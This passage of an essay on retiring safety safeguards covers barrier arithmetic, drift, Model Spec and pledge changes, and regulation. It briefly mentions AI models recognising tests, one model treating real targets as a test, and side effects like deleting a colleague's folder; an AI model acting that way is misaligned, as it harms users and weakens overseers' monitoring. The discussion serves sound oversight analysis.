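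One of his examples is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. People in different parts of the company had made everyday decisions about cargo, passengers, schedules and docking, each trying to run their own part efficiently. None of them could easily see how these decisions combined.

Extra layers of defence make such drift harder to notice, because when one fails, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. Suppose agents issue ten dangerous commands a year, and each of three independent barriers stops 90% of the commands that reach it.

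| Barriers in place | Expected accidents per year | Chance of a year without one | Dangerous commands reaching the last barrier per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 90% | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 10 |

If the developer removes one barrier, the accident rate rises tenfold, but there is still a 90% chance that the next year passes without an accident. Managers could easily conclude that the barrier was unnecessary and remove another. They would learn more by counting the dangerous commands that reach the last barrier, since these also increase tenfold with each removal and are more common than accidents.

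Whether one safeguard can be removed safely also depends on which others are removed. In the monitor example, the access team could remove the folder limit because the monitor covers the same danger, while the monitoring team retires the monitor because of the limit. Each team's evidence would be sound until the other acted. Somebody therefore has to review removals together, preferably somebody whose budget doesn't benefit from them. Even with a formal cycle, people in a hurry to save money can accept weak evidence.

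Rasmussen's account doesn't support keeping every safeguard, however. He argues that people often use up an added safety margin by working closer to the limits of safe operation, as the Norwegian drivers did when they let automatic brakes stop their trains. He also thinks that if one trigger is prevented, another may still cause the accident. He prefers to make those limits visible and let people practise working near them, which he says may be safer than demanding large margins that later shrink.

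Rasmussen's evidence comes largely from investigations of disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, so it can't show how often drift ends badly. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift he described. Because the simulation was built on his assumptions, the result shows that they are consistent with each other, but not how common drift is.

### Replacing detailed rules with judgement

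In October 2026 OpenAI retired much of the detailed style guidance in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version, which had sections on a warm and empathetic default manner and on formatting, such as bullet points and code snippets. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The new version organises its guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation.

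Style rules are sensible ones to remove first. If a model begins to use too many bullet points, users notice within days, hardly anyone is worse off, and OpenAI can restore the rule. Without a rule against destroying data, a model could do serious harm before anyone noticed, and restoring the rule would not recover the data.

The revision added material as well as removing it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports new guidance on context, oversight and human agency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions, found several new pages on context alone, and considered the documents similar in philosophy and practice.

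Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI retired more than style guidance, including whole sections that told the model to love humanity and to be curious. He would have given those sections more weight. Such sections matter for safety only if they change what a model does, which OpenAI could test by training two otherwise identical models, one with the sections and one without.

Mowshowitz also objects to a change concerning side effects, such as the loss of the colleague's folder. OpenAI moved the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects from the "root" level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can. He regrets this, but reports an assessment from Anthropic's Opus model that the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The new version also has a root-level rule that a model should treat side effects as real even if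 the task looks like a test. That rule addresses Mythos 5's mistake of taking real targets for part of a test.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the revised document and says it is exploring new training methods. It hardly matters if OpenAI retires a rule about bullet points before its models have the judgement to replace it, but it would be safer to keep rules about side effects until tests show that the models have that judgement.

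Anthropic's 2026 constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, gives reasons for its guidance and relies heavily on the model's judgement. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's values are still principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue, and that this difference may have grown.

In experiments by Li and colleagues, explaining a rule's purpose worked better than adding subrules, which favours Anthropic's approach. But detailed rules are easier for outsiders to check. Anyone with the logs can tell whether a model obeyed a rule against deleting files outside a folder, while two reasonable people may disagree about whether the same deletion showed good judgement.

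Hale and colleagues describe this trade-off for human workplaces. The more specific the rules, the more situations they don't fit, so people either break them or write further rules for the exceptions. Broad goals have fewer exceptions, but they require more competence from the people who interpret them and more trust from everyone else. AI models have quickly become more competent, but trust in them is harder to establish because they increasingly recognise tests. This is a reason to rely on judgement first in tasks where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

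### A dropped pledge and a disputed reorganisation

Some safeguards are promises or teams, and the evidence that helps in judging a monitor is of little use for judging them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause whether or not its competitors did. The usual argument for dropping such a promise is that a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to less careful rivals without making the world safer. Critics see Anthropic's decision as a retreat from a promise that mattered. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that a November statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and that the statement's organisers cited the February decision.

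The commitment to pause interrupted nobody's daily work, so it was not clutter in the sense that researchers use for forms and permits. Nobody could judge it by how often Anthropic had used it, because such a promise is meant to bind a company when stopping is most expensive, much as an error budget binds the managers of an online service. If the argument about rivals is right, it is a better reason to make the promise conditional than to drop it. Anthropic could commit to pausing if named competitors did the same and outsiders could verify it, which would also give critics a stated condition for restoring the safeguard.

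OpenAI disputes a report that it removed one of its safeguards, the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The *Financial Times* reported in August that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's reply, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". OpenAI says that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an AI-generated entry in a public database, reports the disbanding as fact and classes it as a hazard.

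According to both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate kinds of risk. Constantin reports that the company described the change as streamlining, but objects that no single team now has an overall view of the risks, which was also the problem at Zeebrugge. However, specialists who work alongside the model builders may notice a danger sooner, and a head of safety who hears from all of them can form that overall view.

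A change in the organisation chart is weak evidence about whether oversight has become less effective. OpenAI had already failed to act on the June warnings before the reorganisation. It would be more informative to know who can now halt a test or a release, and whether that person sees the evidence on every kind of risk.

### What the law lets a developer remove

Outside rules can prevent a company from deciding for itself whether to retire a safeguard. Hale and colleagues distinguish three types of rule. An outcome rule sets a required result and lets the company choose the method. A process rule sets out how a company must decide on its safeguards, for example by assessing the risks before any new task. An action rule requires a specific behaviour, such as wearing an approved hard hat on a building site.

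A Mercatus Center paper argues that when outsiders impose a large set of rules prescribing specific actions, they break the cycle through which a company manages its rules. The company can still monitor and enforce such a rule, but it can no longer redesign or scrap the rule when it doesn't fit. It can lobby for a change, which may take years, or quietly ignore the rule. Regulators have little reason to remove rules, because people blame them more for failing to prevent a disaster than for requiring excessive precautions. The paper draws on limited evidence about safety regulation, and its publisher is known for scepticism about regulation. But the argument about who can scrap a rule doesn't depend on whether there is too much regulation overall.

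So far, the main requirements for AI developers mostly leave individual monitors alone.

| Requirement | What it prescribes | Effect on removal |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports under the EU code of practice and California's law | An action | The company has to keep reporting, but can change its monitors |
| A safety framework under the same code and law | A process | The company largely chooses its own safeguards |
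| Safety teams and outside auditors under the White House accord | A process, by voluntary agreement | Auditors may question a removal |
| Minimum standards for internal controls under the accord | Not yet settled | Depends on the wording |

The European code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web. The reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. The deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident. This gives companies an incentive to retire monitors, since a company that does so will find fewer incidents to report. Outsiders limit the effect when they notice the harm themselves, as Hugging Face did, but they would not notice most failures inside a company's own research systems.

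OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company responds to the European code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year. When it makes a material change, it informs two boards and publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. It can therefore drop a safeguard described in the framework, but it must explain why in public, at most a month later. OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail, which comes close to recording when to restore a safeguard.

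The framework covers only severe risks, such as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A monitor that protects shared folders addresses risks far below that threshold, so OpenAI could presumably retire it without telling anyone. The law is therefore not a good reason to keep most minor safeguards that are no longer useful. It also does little to prevent careless removals, because many small safeguards can matter together even if none is material alone.

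None of these requirements sets an outcome in the strict sense, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised actions. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, but it largely decides for itself what level is acceptable. Outcome rules are hard to apply to catastrophes because a regulator can't wait for enough of them to measure a rate. A rule that requires a specific action avoids this problem. For example, an inspector can check that a machine has a guard before anyone is hurt.

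However, an action rule can become outdated as technology changes. Rasmussen reports that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules, which is one reason they came to rely on a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. AI developers replace their models within months. A law requiring chain-of-thought monitoring in every test would have made sense after the Hugging Face breach, but companies might have had to keep running those monitors even after models stopped writing out their reasoning.

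The White House accord could make obsolete safeguards easier or harder to remove, depending on how its standards are written. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If the standards name particular monitors, those monitors will be hard to retire. If they instead require each company to show an auditor how it detects unauthorised actions, and how well that works on cases the company hasn't seen, a company could replace an obsolete monitor without a change to the standards.
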